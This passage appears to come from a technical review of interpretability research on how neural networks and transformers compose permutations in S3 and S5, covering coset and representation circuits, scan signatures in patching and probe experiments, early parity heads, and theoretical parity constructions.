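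Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They tested every neuron against every subgroup. In over 99.2% of neurons, sorting by some subgroup's cosets reduced the variance, usually to almost zero. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that each neuron outputs zero only when its input is zero, reduced average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ without retraining.

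The two teams agreed that neurons line up with particular irreducible representations. Stander and colleagues regarded this as a side effect, because any function constant on cosets involves only certain representations. Apart from the sign representation, they found no matrices in the weights and no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied any. They also found that neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero between neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, even though such neurons often shared a representation.

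### One mechanism behind both

Wu and colleagues argue that both accounts are incomplete. The matrix account does not explain how the ReLUs multiply. The coset account does not specify which values a neuron assigns to its cosets or explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation.

Their own account starts from a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the two-dimensional representation of S3, these are the three corners of the triangle. In the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron has one corner v for the left factor and one corner w for the right, and all neurons in a circuit share a direction d. Up to scaling,

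l(a) = vᵀρ(a)d, r(b) = −dᵀρ(b)w, u(c) = −vᵀρ(c)w.

Here vᵀρ(a) is the corner to which a moves v, and multiplying by d gives that corner's height along the direction d. The right factor works the same way, starting from w. The neuron's input is therefore the difference between the two corners' heights, which is zero when the corners are the same. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are possible heights for the five corners of the standard representation, so the coset neuron is a special case of this one.

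A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, so it has 9 neurons for S3 and 25 for the standard representation of S5. The scores below are for S3, with corners of length 1 at heights 1, 0 and −1.

| Candidate c | Trace score | Nine-neuron score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product ab | 2 | 2 |
| The other two of the same parity | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| The three of opposite parity | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |

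The circuit never computes the trace, but its scores follow the trace closely. This may partly explain why Chughtai and colleagues found a strong but imperfect match.

Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, though both have four dimensions. The number of corners also explains this difference. The standard representation needs 5 corners and 25 neurons, while its product with the sign needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

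To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for each one. The program builds an idealised network that follows the circuit exactly and calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. It then bounds the difference between the idealised scores and the real ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair of permutations.

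The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, many of which lacked some pairs of corners or used different directions d in different neurons. A similar program built from the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against cosets, since that program may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions only weakly support the coset account.

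### Longer products without attention

Marchetti and colleagues extended the problem from multiplying two elements to multiplying k, using a two-layer network, still without attention. They encode each element, including the product, as a different rearrangement of a fixed list x that has one number per group element. The one-hot code, where x is a single 1 among zeros, is a special case.

They prove that the network learns one irreducible representation at a time. The loss stays level while neurons align with a representation and drops when those neurons grow. The next representation is the one, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

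‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C n)^((k−1)/2).

Here n is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 for real representations, including all those of S3 and S5, and 2 for the others. The matrix x̂[ρ] is the Fourier coefficient of the encoding, which is the sum of the conjugate transposes ρ(g)† weighted by the entries of x. Its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector.

With a one-hot code, every norm is 1 and smaller representations come first. In S3, the sign scores 1, while the two-dimensional representation scores 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.04 for k = 10. A different encoding can reverse this order if the norm of the two-dimensional representation is more than 1.12 times that of the sign for k = 2, or 1.33 times for k = 10. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that Chughtai and colleagues saw no strict order by dimension because the effect is weak for pairs. However, the formula gives both four-dimensional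 representations of S5 the same score under a one-hot code, so it doesn't explain why the ReLU networks favored one of them.

The proof assumes mean squared error as the loss, training on all possible sequences at once, starting weights that shrink towards zero, and a polynomial in place of the ReLU. It also assumes that neurons stay aligned with their representation once they start to grow. Experiments support this assumption, but the paper proves it only for a simplified network.

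The width grows exponentially because each neuron adds its inputs before applying the polynomial, while the task needs their product. For three numbers,

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³.

In general, such a formula needs at least 2^(k−1) powers. A total width of (k + 1)2^k Σ n^(k+1) is provably enough, where the sum runs over the non-trivial representations, counting complex-conjugate pairs once. This is 108 neurons for pairs in S3 and about 23 million for ten elements of S3. The width experiments used only cyclic groups, in which order does not matter.

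Multiplying adjacent pairs in about log2 k layers avoids this cost. The width for each pair grows as |G|^(3/2), where |G| is the size of the group, and does not depend on the sequence length. Marchetti and colleagues constructed this deeper network by hand from copies of the two-element network, and did not show that training would find it. In their construction, each irreducible representation passes through the layers separately, so parity has its own channel throughout.

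None of these four works examines the multiplication step inside a trained scan. The closest evidence comes from one-layer transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on pairs. All four of their S5 runs learned the sign and one of the two four-dimensional representations. A scan layer has a harder task because its factors are vectors that earlier layers computed, and later layers must be able to multiply the result again. Marchetti and colleagues also leave open when transformers learn to multiply in parallel and when they learn to exploit the group's structure.

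## Evidence that trained models compose by scanning

A transformer could learn any of several algorithms for composing permutations, and correct answers alone are not enough to tell which one it uses. Li and colleagues therefore worked out what results prefix patching and linear probes should give for each algorithm. They compared these predictions, which they call signatures, with measurements on their trained networks.

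### How far the first action has travelled

The two inputs in a prefix-patching experiment differ only in a_0. Restoring the clean activations at positions 0 to t after layer l recovers the clean answer if those positions include every vector through which a_0 can still affect the last position. This effect moves along the sequence at a different speed in each algorithm.

In the sequential algorithm, position l holds the state s_l after layer l, and position l + 1 reads it in the next layer. Every later state depends on a_0 only through the vector at position l. Restoring a prefix after layer l therefore works if the prefix reaches position l and has no effect if it stops earlier. On a map with one row per layer and one column per prefix length, this boundary moves one column per layer, so the patches that work fill a triangle.

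In a fully parallel algorithm, every position gathers the information it needs within a fixed number of layers. Until then, the effect of a_0 is still at position 0, so restoring any prefix is enough to recover the answer. Afterwards, the last position already holds its answer, so restoring activations has no effect unless it covers the whole sequence. The successful patches form an L, with one arm across the early layers and the other down the column for the last position.

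The L is sharp only if the algorithm works in a single stage. The constant-depth method for S3 first counts flips, then adds up turns whose direction depends on the count. If the corruption changes whether a_0 is a flip, every position holds a wrong count between the two stages, and restoring a prefix corrects only some of these counts. The patched network would then usually output a state that is neither the clean nor the corrupted one.

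In a scan, position t holds the product of the last 2^l actions after layer l, so a_0 has affected only positions 0 to 2^l − 1. Restoring the prefix up to position 2^l − 1 is therefore always enough. This limit doubles with each layer, so the map shows an exponential curve.

A shorter prefix is sometimes enough, because the last position T will use only the blocks that end at T, T − 2^l, T − 2 × 2^l and so on. The block containing a_0 ends at position T mod 2^l. The table shows the last position that the restored prefix must include.

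| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action per layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Parallel, finishing in layer 3 (100 actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Scan, 128 actions | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
| Scan, 100 actions | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 35 | 99 |

Li and colleagues describe the regular case, in which the answer at position t depends on position t/2 one layer before the end and on position t/4 a layer before that. This halving pattern fits 128 actions. With 100 actions, strict halving gives an uneven staircase, so a smooth curve at that length would suggest a looser scan that joins segments of unequal size.

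### When the state becomes readable

The same reasoning predicts what a state probe should show at each layer. Suppose a fraction f of the positions have finished after some layer. The probe can be perfect at those positions. With uniformly random actions, an unfinished block gives no information about the state, so elsewhere the probe can only guess. Its average accuracy is then

f + (1 − f)/|G|,

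where |G| is 6 for S3 and 120 for S5. For 100 actions from S3, this gives the following percentages.

| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action per layer | 17.5 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Scan | 17.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 70.0 | 100 |

The sequential algorithm gives a straight line, and the scan gives an exponential curve. With a parallel algorithm, the probe's accuracy would rise from near chance to perfect at one fixed layer, regardless of sequence length.

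In a parallel algorithm for S3, parity is an intermediate result, so the parity probe should reach 100% accuracy by a fixed layer. In the sequential algorithm and the scan, parity becomes available only with the state. The parity probe's accuracy then either rises along with the state probe's or, if the network does not encode parity linearly, stays at 50%.

### Two groups of trained networks

Li and colleagues found two kinds of patching map on both S3 and S5. One kind had the exponential curve of the scan. The other also had a region that points to a separate early computation of parity. Every network's probe curves and patching map indicated the same group. When they later sorted larger numbers of runs by accuracy at different lengths, they included a third category, "neither".

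No network matched the signature of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one. The sequential result is expected, since twelve layers are far too few to process 100 actions at one action per layer. The parallel result on S3 is more informative, because a constant-depth method exists there and the networks did not fully learn it.

Transformers can compose step by step when they write each intermediate state into their own output. In the A5 experiments of *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), activation patching located nearly the same components at every step: the first feed-forward block, at the position of that step's input, and late feed-forward blocks at the last position. Such a network reuses one circuit to compute each new state. By contrast, the networks of Li and colleagues have to compute the whole composition within their layers.

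The researchers also split the corrupted inputs by whether the corrupted final state had the same parity as the clean one. In the associative-scan models, both sets gave the same exponential curve. An associative scan would produce this result because no information about a_0, including its parity, reaches the last position before the final join. A network that computed parity separately would respond differently to the two sets.

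### Deleting positions

Prefix patching follows the effect of one action. Replacing vectors with zeros, as Li and colleagues did, shows which other positions the prediction still depends on. When they deleted suffixes, they left the last position intact because it holds the accumulated result, and overwriting it almost always destroys the prediction.

If the model composes by scanning, then after layer l the last position already contains the last 2^l actions, so it no longer needs the 2^l − 1 positions just before it. It needs only itself and every 2^l-th position before it. For 100 actions, the predicted numbers are as follows.

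| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensable positions just before the last | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 99 |
| Positions still needed, including the last | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The suffix that the researchers could delete without affecting the prediction grew exponentially with depth. When they deleted one position at a time, every position mattered in the early layers, the important positions were further apart in later layers, and near the end of the network no single deletion mattered. Both results also held for the networks in the parity group, so they are evidence for scanning in general but do not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

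Harmless deletions are more reliable evidence than harmful ones. Deleting a vector replaces it with zeros, which the network never encounters in normal use, so a deletion can cause damage just by giving later layers an input they cannot process. If the network still answers correctly after a deletion, it did not need the deleted vectors.

Li and colleagues call the growth exponential but do not report a fitted rate, which would be more informative about the mechanism than the shape of the curve. A scan that joins three blocks at a time also gives an exponential curve, with base 3. In Pythia, a strictly pairwise scan would double the boundary only every second layer and could not cover all 100 actions, so a fitted rate could show how the networks cover them all.

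### Readable states with unreadable parity

In all the networks, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. For S3, Li and colleagues also measured the average probability that the probe assigned to the right answer at sequence lengths from 5 to 100 actions. The length of the sequences whose states a layer encoded grew exponentially with depth.

In the associative-scan models, parity was linearly readable either at no layer or only at the last layer, depending on the network. The researchers illustrated both cases by plotting the final vectors along three principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In one S3 network, even and odd states overlapped in a plot that covered 41.8% of the variance. In another, a GPT-2 model trained from random weights, a plane separated them in a plot that covered 49.9%. Three components cannot rule out a separating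 direction elsewhere in the vector, so the evidence that parity was not linearly readable in the first network comes from the parity probe.

The two-dimensional representation of S3, like the six states on a hexagon, makes the exact state linearly readable but not its parity. If a network stores each state as the four entries of its 2 × 2 matrix, a linear probe can identify each state by a trace score. But the three even matrices sum to zero, and so do the three odd ones. If all states are equally common, the best logistic-regression probe therefore predicts 50% for each parity on every input.

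The matrix still encodes parity in its determinant, which is 1 for rotations and −1 for reflections, but a linear probe cannot compute a determinant because that requires multiplying entries. Adding one dimension for the sign representation would let a linear probe read the parity. The same holds for S5 with the 16 entries of the standard representation. The two kinds of associative-scan model may therefore differ only in whether the final encoding of the state includes the sign. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

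### The attention graphs

If a network scans, its attention should also form a tree. Li and colleagues drew this as a graph, with a node for each position at each layer and an edge wherever a position reads from another position in the layer below. Attention is dense, so they kept only the strongest connections. For each pair of positions they took the largest weight that any head in the layer gave to the connection, and they kept the edge if it met three conditions:

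- the weight was above 0.95;
- the source was among the three positions to which the reader attended most;
- the reader was among the ten positions that attended most to the source.

They then plotted only the part of the graph connected to the last position at the last layer, for one associative-scan model on three sample inputs. The result resembled a tree in which later layers attended over wider windows and had nodes further apart.

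The tree had redundant edges, and some edges crossed. Li and colleagues suspect that they were seeing several overlapping trees, since the network must also produce answers for all the earlier positions. But in a strict scan, trees for other positions would not add edges to this part of the graph. The last position's answer depends on exactly 99 joins, each with one fetch, and a position that takes part in them performs the same fetches for its own answer. The extra edges therefore mean that some positions read more than the strict rule requires. The trees could still overlap as the researchers suggest if the joins were irregular, for example if a position combined blocks of different lengths for different purposes.

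The selection rule also favours a tree. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so at most one source can exceed the 0.95 threshold. The rule keeps heads that copy from a single position, as a scan requires, and removes heads that spread their attention, whatever those heads do. High attention weights also show only where a head reads, not what it copies or whether later layers use it. The attention graphs are therefore weaker evidence than the patching maps.

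### Block products

The signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence, and Li and colleagues expect the actual mechanism to depend on input features that none of the idealised algorithms capture. The patching maps show how far the effect of a_0 has moved, but not its form. A network that gathered raw actions from ever wider windows and multiplied them only at the end would produce similar maps.

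The state probes make this alternative less likely. At the start of the sequence, a state is itself a block product. For example, s_7 is the product a_0 ... a_7, so if a probe recovers s_7 after some layer, the network has already multiplied those eight actions by then. It remains untested whether position 50 at the same layer holds the product a_43 ... a_50. This is a reasonable guess because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, but the network can use position information to treat early positions differently.

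The last join is another reason to expect that the network computes partial products. With 100 actions, a strict scan ends by combining s_35 with the effect of the other 64 actions. If the network had only gathered those 64 actions without multiplying any of them, it would have to multiply them all in the few layers left. This seems implausible on S5, where no counting shortcut is known, so the network probably stores partial products in some compressed form.

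A direct test would probe for the products of consecutive actions. In a strict scan with one join per layer, a probe on position 50 after layer 2 should recover a_47 a_48 a_49 a_50. It should fail on the product of the last three or the last five actions, because each differs from the four-action product by a random action that the four-action product does not reveal. No published study seems to have run this test. Li and colleagues probed only for the state and its parity. Zhang and Li probed transformers for the coset that contains the state and for the state's index within that coset.

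Researchers could also test whether a block's vector depends only on its product. The actions 213, 231, 231 and 132 multiply to 123, and so do four copies of 123. If position 3 holds the product of the first four actions after layer 2, copying its vector from a run that starts with one of these blocks into a run that starts with the other should not change the answer at position 7. If the network instead spreads partial results over several positions, the copy would combine pieces from different runs and could change the answer.

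Zhang and Li performed a similar exchange in recurrent networks trained on A5. They swapped the components of the hidden state in a few directions between two runs, then gave both runs the same inputs. The network's later predictions followed the coset of the donor run. A recurrent network has only one running state, so the experiment provides no evidence about blocks in a transformer, but it shows that such a test is practical.

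### What a probe can and cannot show

Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (later retitled *Refit the Probe*), followed the state of S3 through smaller networks. The study compared transformers with recurrent networks such as the LSTM and with Mamba, a state-space model that also carries a state from step to step. The networks had four layers and a 128-number vector at each position. They were trained on 50,000 sequences of 40 actions, with a label at every position. Each action was one of two permutations, a swap or a rotation of all three objects.

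The table shows the state probe's accuracy after each layer, averaged over four runs and rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |

Jiang concludes that a readable state builds up gradually in transformers on this task but appears late in the other networks. The contrast is clear for the LSTM but not for Mamba, whose curve is at least as gradual as the transformer's until the last layer.

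The probe did not learn the task itself. When Jiang trained it on labels from other sequences, it scored about 17.7%, the same as guessing from position alone. Probes found almost no trace of the state in language models that had not been trained on the task. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they scored 21.7% on S3 at the best layer, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

The transformer's gradual rise in accuracy fits a scan, but not a strict pairwise one. If every position were either finished or at chance, the rescaled accuracy would equal the fraction of finished positions, and the four values would correspond to about 7, 11, 18 and 37 of the 40 positions. A pairwise scan would finish 2, 4, 8 and 16. Four layers are enough only if some layers join more than two blocks, which is easier with two possible actions. Seven actions have 128 possible combinations with two choices for each,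 and 279,936 with all six permutations.

A network that computed only the parity at every position would score 0.2 on this scale, close to the transformer's 0.181 after layer 1. The average alone therefore can't distinguish exact results at a few positions from partial information at all of them. Li and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by probing parity separately and breaking the results down by length.

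Jiang also trained the networks on a task with nested brackets, where the answer is the current nesting depth. The order reversed on this task. The transformer's state was readable after the first layer (0.993), while the recurrent networks and Mamba mostly took another layer or two. The first version of the paper attributed the difference to whether the task involved running products or nesting. The revised version tested this explanation by making predictions for three new tasks in advance. None of the predictions held for both transformers and Mamba, and Jiang dropped the classification. The gradual rise on S3 is therefore a finding about that task, and there is no established rule for when to expect it on others.

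The title *Refit the Probe* refers to a problem with a common test of whether a network uses the information a probe finds. A probe for two classes reads one direction in the vector. The test deletes that direction and checks whether the network's answers get worse. Jiang found that a new probe trained on the remaining vector could still recover the information, even after every direction the original probe used had been deleted (five directions for the six states of S3).

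Suppose two directions both encode parity, one slightly more cleanly than the other. A probe may rely mostly on the cleaner one, and deleting it leaves the other for later layers to read. If the model's answers do not change, the network may be using the other direction, so the test does not show that parity is irrelevant.

The test can be misleading, as it was for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned on S3. Jiang measured damage as the share of above-chance accuracy lost. Deleting the probe's main direction at the last layer removed 1.67%. Deleting all five directions removed at most 4.2% at any layer, and in ten of the twelve layers it did no more damage than deleting five random directions. A small loss is expected if the state survives the deletion, so these results don't establish that the network hardly uses the state. The probe also located the state poorly in this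 model, reaching only 63.0% accuracy at its best layer.

Jiang then erased the information more thoroughly, repeatedly deleting directions and training new probes until a new probe performed at chance. In the four-layer transformer on S3, this removed 96.8% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 3.9% for the same number of random directions. The network clearly needed the information the probes could read. However, Jiang did this at the layer where the state was most readable, which for S3 is the last one. The network's output is a linear readout of that layer's vector, so removing all linear information about the state would almost inevitably ruin the answer. The result therefore provides little evidence about what the earlier layers use.

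Larger networks hold more copies. In Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the simpler task of tracking parity, Jiang deleted directions until the probe fell to chance or 256 of the 768 were gone. The average was 140, and some runs reached the limit with the probe still above chance.

These results affect the probe curves of Li and colleagues more than their patching maps. A probe reads only some of the directions that may carry the state, and later layers may use others. Activation patching replaces the entire vector at a position, so a second copy of the information in that vector cannot hide the effect.

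Jiang demonstrated the difference in a fine-tuned Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Deleting the parity probe's direction at the last layer reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. But one layer earlier, copying the clean vector at a single position into a corrupted run restored 97.5% of the difference between the two runs, and 98.4% on the bracket task. Jiang did not repeat the patching on S3 or in a transformer. The argument still applies in those cases because it depends only on replacing the whole vector, as prefix patching does at every restored position.

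## The early parity signal

The parity-associative scan splits the state into two parts and computes them at different times. Li and colleagues describe each position's vector as a pair of registers, h(t, l) = (ε(t, l), κ(t, l)). ε holds the parity of the state s_t, and κ holds the parity complement, which is the remaining information needed to determine the state. The complement can take three values in S3 and sixty in S5. Early layers compute ε at every position, and later layers keep it unchanged while a scan builds up κ. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to compose permutations this way.

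A network can compute the parity ε first because it depends only on the number of odd actions, not their order. The table shows this for the eight S3 actions used to illustrate the scan.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 213 | 231 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 213 | 312 |
| Parity of the action | odd | even | even | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
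| Odd actions so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| State | 213 | 321 | 132 | 123 | 231 | 213 | 123 | 312 |
| Parity of the state | odd | odd | odd | even | even | odd | even | even |

Each position can compute the parity from the raw actions, without any partial product, and the number of layers need not grow with the sequence length. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues simplifies this by setting ε(t, 0) to the finished parity before the first layer, whereas a trained network needs some layers to compute it.

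### What the parity is worth

Knowing the parity gives one bit of information about the state, which doubles the chance of guessing it, to 1/3 on S3 and 1/60 on S5. A uniformly random state has log2 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy in S3 and 6.91 in S5, so the parity removes 39% of the uncertainty in S3 but only 14% in S5. In A5 every action is even, so the parity gives no information about the state.

At a position whose state the network cannot yet compute, predicting the parity correctly lowers the cross-entropy training loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, in both groups. The loss falls from 1.79 to 1.10 on S3 and from 4.79 to 4.09 on S5.

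Zhang and Li provide an independent check on these figures. They trained four-layer transformers on both groups and scored them on positions 17 to 100, most of which are beyond the range of exact tracking. Among answers with the right parity, 33.32% to 33.39% were the exact state on S3 and 1.65% to 1.66% on S5. Guessing evenly among the states with the right parity would give 33.33% and 1.67%. They also prove that, in these two groups, parity is the only property of a product that can be reliably determined from a summary that ignores the order of the permutations.

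### Heads that attend to odd actions

The most direct sign of a separate parity stage is in the attention weights. In the early layers of the parity-associative networks, Li and colleagues found heads that put nearly all their weight on odd actions, and they call these parity heads.

To measure how far a head behaves this way, they defined a parity head score. For each sequence length t from 5 up to a maximum L, they compared the head's average weight on the odd actions with its average weight on the even ones. The head passes at length t if

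mean weight on odd actions − 0.95 × CI > mean weight on even actions,

where CI is the confidence interval around the odd average. The score is the share of lengths at which the head passes. L was 80 for S3 and 50 for S5. The table gives the three highest scores among all heads in each kind of network, averaged over 100 sequences, with layers numbered from 0.

| Group and mechanism | Highest | Next | Third |
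| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3, parity-associative | 90.1% (layer 1) | 86.4% (layer 1) | 67.1% (layer 0) |
| S3, associative | 3.3% (layer 0) | 3.0% (layer 2) | 2.0% (layer 11) |
| S5, parity-associative | 83.6% (layer 3) | 80.6% (layer 3) | 50.3% (layer 2) |
| S5, associative | 5.9% (layer 0) | 3.8% (layer 0) | 3.2% (layer 0) |

The gap between the two kinds of network is wide enough that the details of the test hardly matter. A head with no preference would pass at a few lengths by chance, so scores of 2% to 6% are not evidence of one. The 50.3% on S5 is the least certain of the high scores, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across sequences.

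The score measures how consistently a head gives odd actions more weight than even ones, not how much more. A head that gave each odd action a weight of 0.02 and each even one 0.01 could score as high as a head that gave even actions no weight. The evidence for near-exclusive attention to odd actions comes from plots of the weights in individual heads. Some of these heads are also local, with one responding to odd actions around the middle of the sequence and another to those near the end.

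Li and colleagues' evidence that the network uses an early parity comes from patching experiments. These experiments overwrite whole vectors, so they do not identify the heads responsible. The researchers report no experiment in which they switched off the parity heads.

### When a probe can read the parity

In the parity-associative networks, a linear probe could read the parity from early intermediate layers, long before it could read most of the states.

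In the S3 results, broken down by sequence length, from roughly layer 2 the state probe on parity-associative networks gave the correct state an average probability of about 1/3, which is what the parity alone allows.

A level of 1/3 on the long sequences means the network has partial information about each one, and the parity probe shows that this information is parity. A network could also average 1/3 across all sequences by solving one in five and guessing at random on the rest, but a scan would solve the short sequences first and leave the long ones near 1/6.

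### Changing the first action with and without changing the parity

Prefix patching can test whether the rest of the network uses the early parity, provided that researchers separate same-parity from opposite-parity input pairs. In the associative-scan networks, this split did not change the patching map.

For a same-parity pair, the register ε holds the same value in both runs, and only κ differs. Restoring a prefix should therefore give the same exponential curve as in an associative scan. For an opposite-parity pair, the outcome depends on the layer. Before the parity stage, the last position does not yet encode whether a_0 was odd, so restoring a long enough prefix corrects both registers. After the parity stage, the last position already holds the wrong parity, and no patch that leaves out this position can correct it. The complement can still be corrected, because the scan has not yet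 carried it to the last position.

Suppose a patch after the parity stage restores a prefix that is long enough to correct the complement but leaves out the last position. The patched network should then output a state with the clean complement and the corrupted parity. The table shows the expected result when the clean state is even with complement A.

| Corrupted state | Output after the patch | Normalised logit difference |
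| --- | --- | --- |
| even, B | even, A (the clean state) | 1 |
| odd, B | odd, A (a third state) | K / (P + K) |
| odd, A | odd, A (the corrupted state) | 0 |

The middle entry assumes that the two registers contribute separately to the logits, the parity by P and the complement by K. The clean answer leads by P + K in the clean run and trails by P + K in the corrupted run. In the patched run, the complement adds K to the clean answer's lead and the parity subtracts P, so the lead is K − P. The normalised logit difference is therefore K / (P + K), which is 0.5 when P = K.

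The results matched these predictions. In the parity-associative networks, same-parity pairs gave the exponential curve. Opposite-parity pairs gave a map that Li and colleagues call roughly parallel, with an L-shaped component like that of a fully parallel algorithm. Patches before the parity stage produced predictions of the correct parity, and patches after it produced predictions of the incorrect parity. In a middle region between the two, restoring a prefix moved the output only partway towards the clean answer. Li and colleagues estimate from the opposite-parity map that the networks compute parity around layers 3 to 5.

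This experiment is the strongest evidence for a separate parity stage, because it shows both that the parity arrives early and that the output depends on it. It is weaker evidence that the stage takes a fixed number of layers, because the sequences had at most 100 actions and a scan over parities alone could cover that many in three layers. Five blocks have only 2^5 = 32 combinations of parities, so each layer could join five blocks, and three layers would cover 5^3 = 125 actions. The resulting steep curve would be hard to tell by eye from an L with a rounded corner. The parity heads make such a scan less likely, since they gather many odd actions at once instead of fetching a few blocks. Training on much longer sequences and checking whether the parity stage moved to deeper layers would settle the question.

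### Two estimates that do not quite agree

The length-resolved probe places the parity at roughly layer 2, and the patching experiment places it at layers 3 to 5. In choosing where to attach an extra parity loss during training, Li and colleagues also give layer 3 as a typical layer where their probes find the parity.

The patching estimate is unexpectedly later than the probe's. Patching detects when the effect of a_0 on the parity has reached the last position in any form, including a raw count. A linear probe detects it only once the network has converted the count to odd or even. If a single network computed the parity once, the patching estimate should therefore be no later than the probe's.

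This may be partly because the length-resolved probe covered only S3, where the parity heads are in layers 0 and 1. In S5 they are in layers 2 and 3, which fits the patching estimate better. The S3 figure also makes sense if the network is a Pythia model, because a count that heads gather in layer 1 of such a model reaches a feed-forward step only in layer 2.

Another possibility is that later layers read the early positions again after the parity first becomes readable. Then restoring those positions could still change the answer's parity. Li and colleagues describe all three estimates as approximate and give no layer-by-layer figures for separate runs, which would distinguish these explanations.

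### How attention could turn a count into odd or even

The parity heads' attention patterns show which actions the network attends to, but Li and colleagues do not show how it computes parity from them. If a head spread its attention equally over the odd actions and gave none to the rest, it would lose the count of odd actions, because attention weights add up to 1. Its output would be the average of what the odd actions hold, which is the same for one odd action as for fifty.

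Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a one-layer construction for sequences up to a chosen length T. Its attention head gives every action the same weight, 1/(2T), and an extra padding position receives the remaining weight. Odd actions have the value 1 and even actions 0, so the output is the number of odd actions divided by 2T. When T is 100, each odd action adds 0.005. An action's parity changes the value the head copies but not the attention weight, so this head would have a parity head score of zero. The low parity head scores in the associative-scan networks therefore do not on their own rule out counting.

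Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, use a head much closer to the ones that Li and colleagues observed. They state the problem for strings of 0s and 1s, where the 1s play the part of the odd actions. The head gives each 1 a weight proportional to 1 and each 0 a weight proportional to α/n, where n is the length and α is a small constant. If the string has k ones, their share of the attention is

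1 / (1 + α(1/k − 1/n)).

The tiny share of attention that leaks to the 0s encodes the number of 1s. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, fifty 1s receive 99.900% of the attention and fifty-one receive 99.904%. Heads that attend "almost" exclusively to odd actions could therefore still count them, although later steps would have to amplify very small differences. Nobody has checked whether the leak in the trained heads varies with the count in this way.

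The local heads suggest that a network could also find the parity of each stretch separately and combine the results, since parities add. Kozachinskiy and colleagues do something similar in their final step. They split the input into interleaved parts and combine the parts' parities in a feed-forward layer, though each part still needs its own count.

Once a network has the count, it must apply a function that flips with every step. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, do this by using the count as an address, in two layers:

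1. A head averages over the whole string, which gives every position the fraction k/n.
2. The feed-forward step at position i compares k/n with i/n and leaves a mark only where i = k.
3. In the next layer, one head attends more to odd-numbered positions and another more to even-numbered ones. The difference between their outputs shows which kind of position holds the mark, and so whether k is odd.

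This construction works at every length, but its signal weakens as the string grows. For even n, the final signal is at most 2/n², so at n = 100 the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.50005. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore the confidence. The construction also requires each position to have access to the full length n, which positions in a causal model lack. *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, a three-layer construction from 2025, removes the dependence on length but still lets every position attend to the whole input.

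Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this requirement too, using four layers and causal attention. Their network focuses attention on position k sharply enough to keep the answer clear at any length. Its position codes include the tenth power of the position, which is 10^20 at position 100, so the result is better read as a proof that such a network can exist than as a guess about how trained networks work.

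They also prove that a single network that works at every length needs at least two layers. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so all n positions are sensitive. For a function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average number of sensitive positions grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. The one-layer construction of Liu and colleagues avoids this limit because its feed-forward step grows with T. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) reports a bound by Hsu that applies even at a fixed length. If a linear map has to read the answer directly from the heads, the network needs at least n/4 of them, or 25 for a hundred actions. Any one-layer solution with few heads therefore depends on its feed-forward step to do the "modulo 2".

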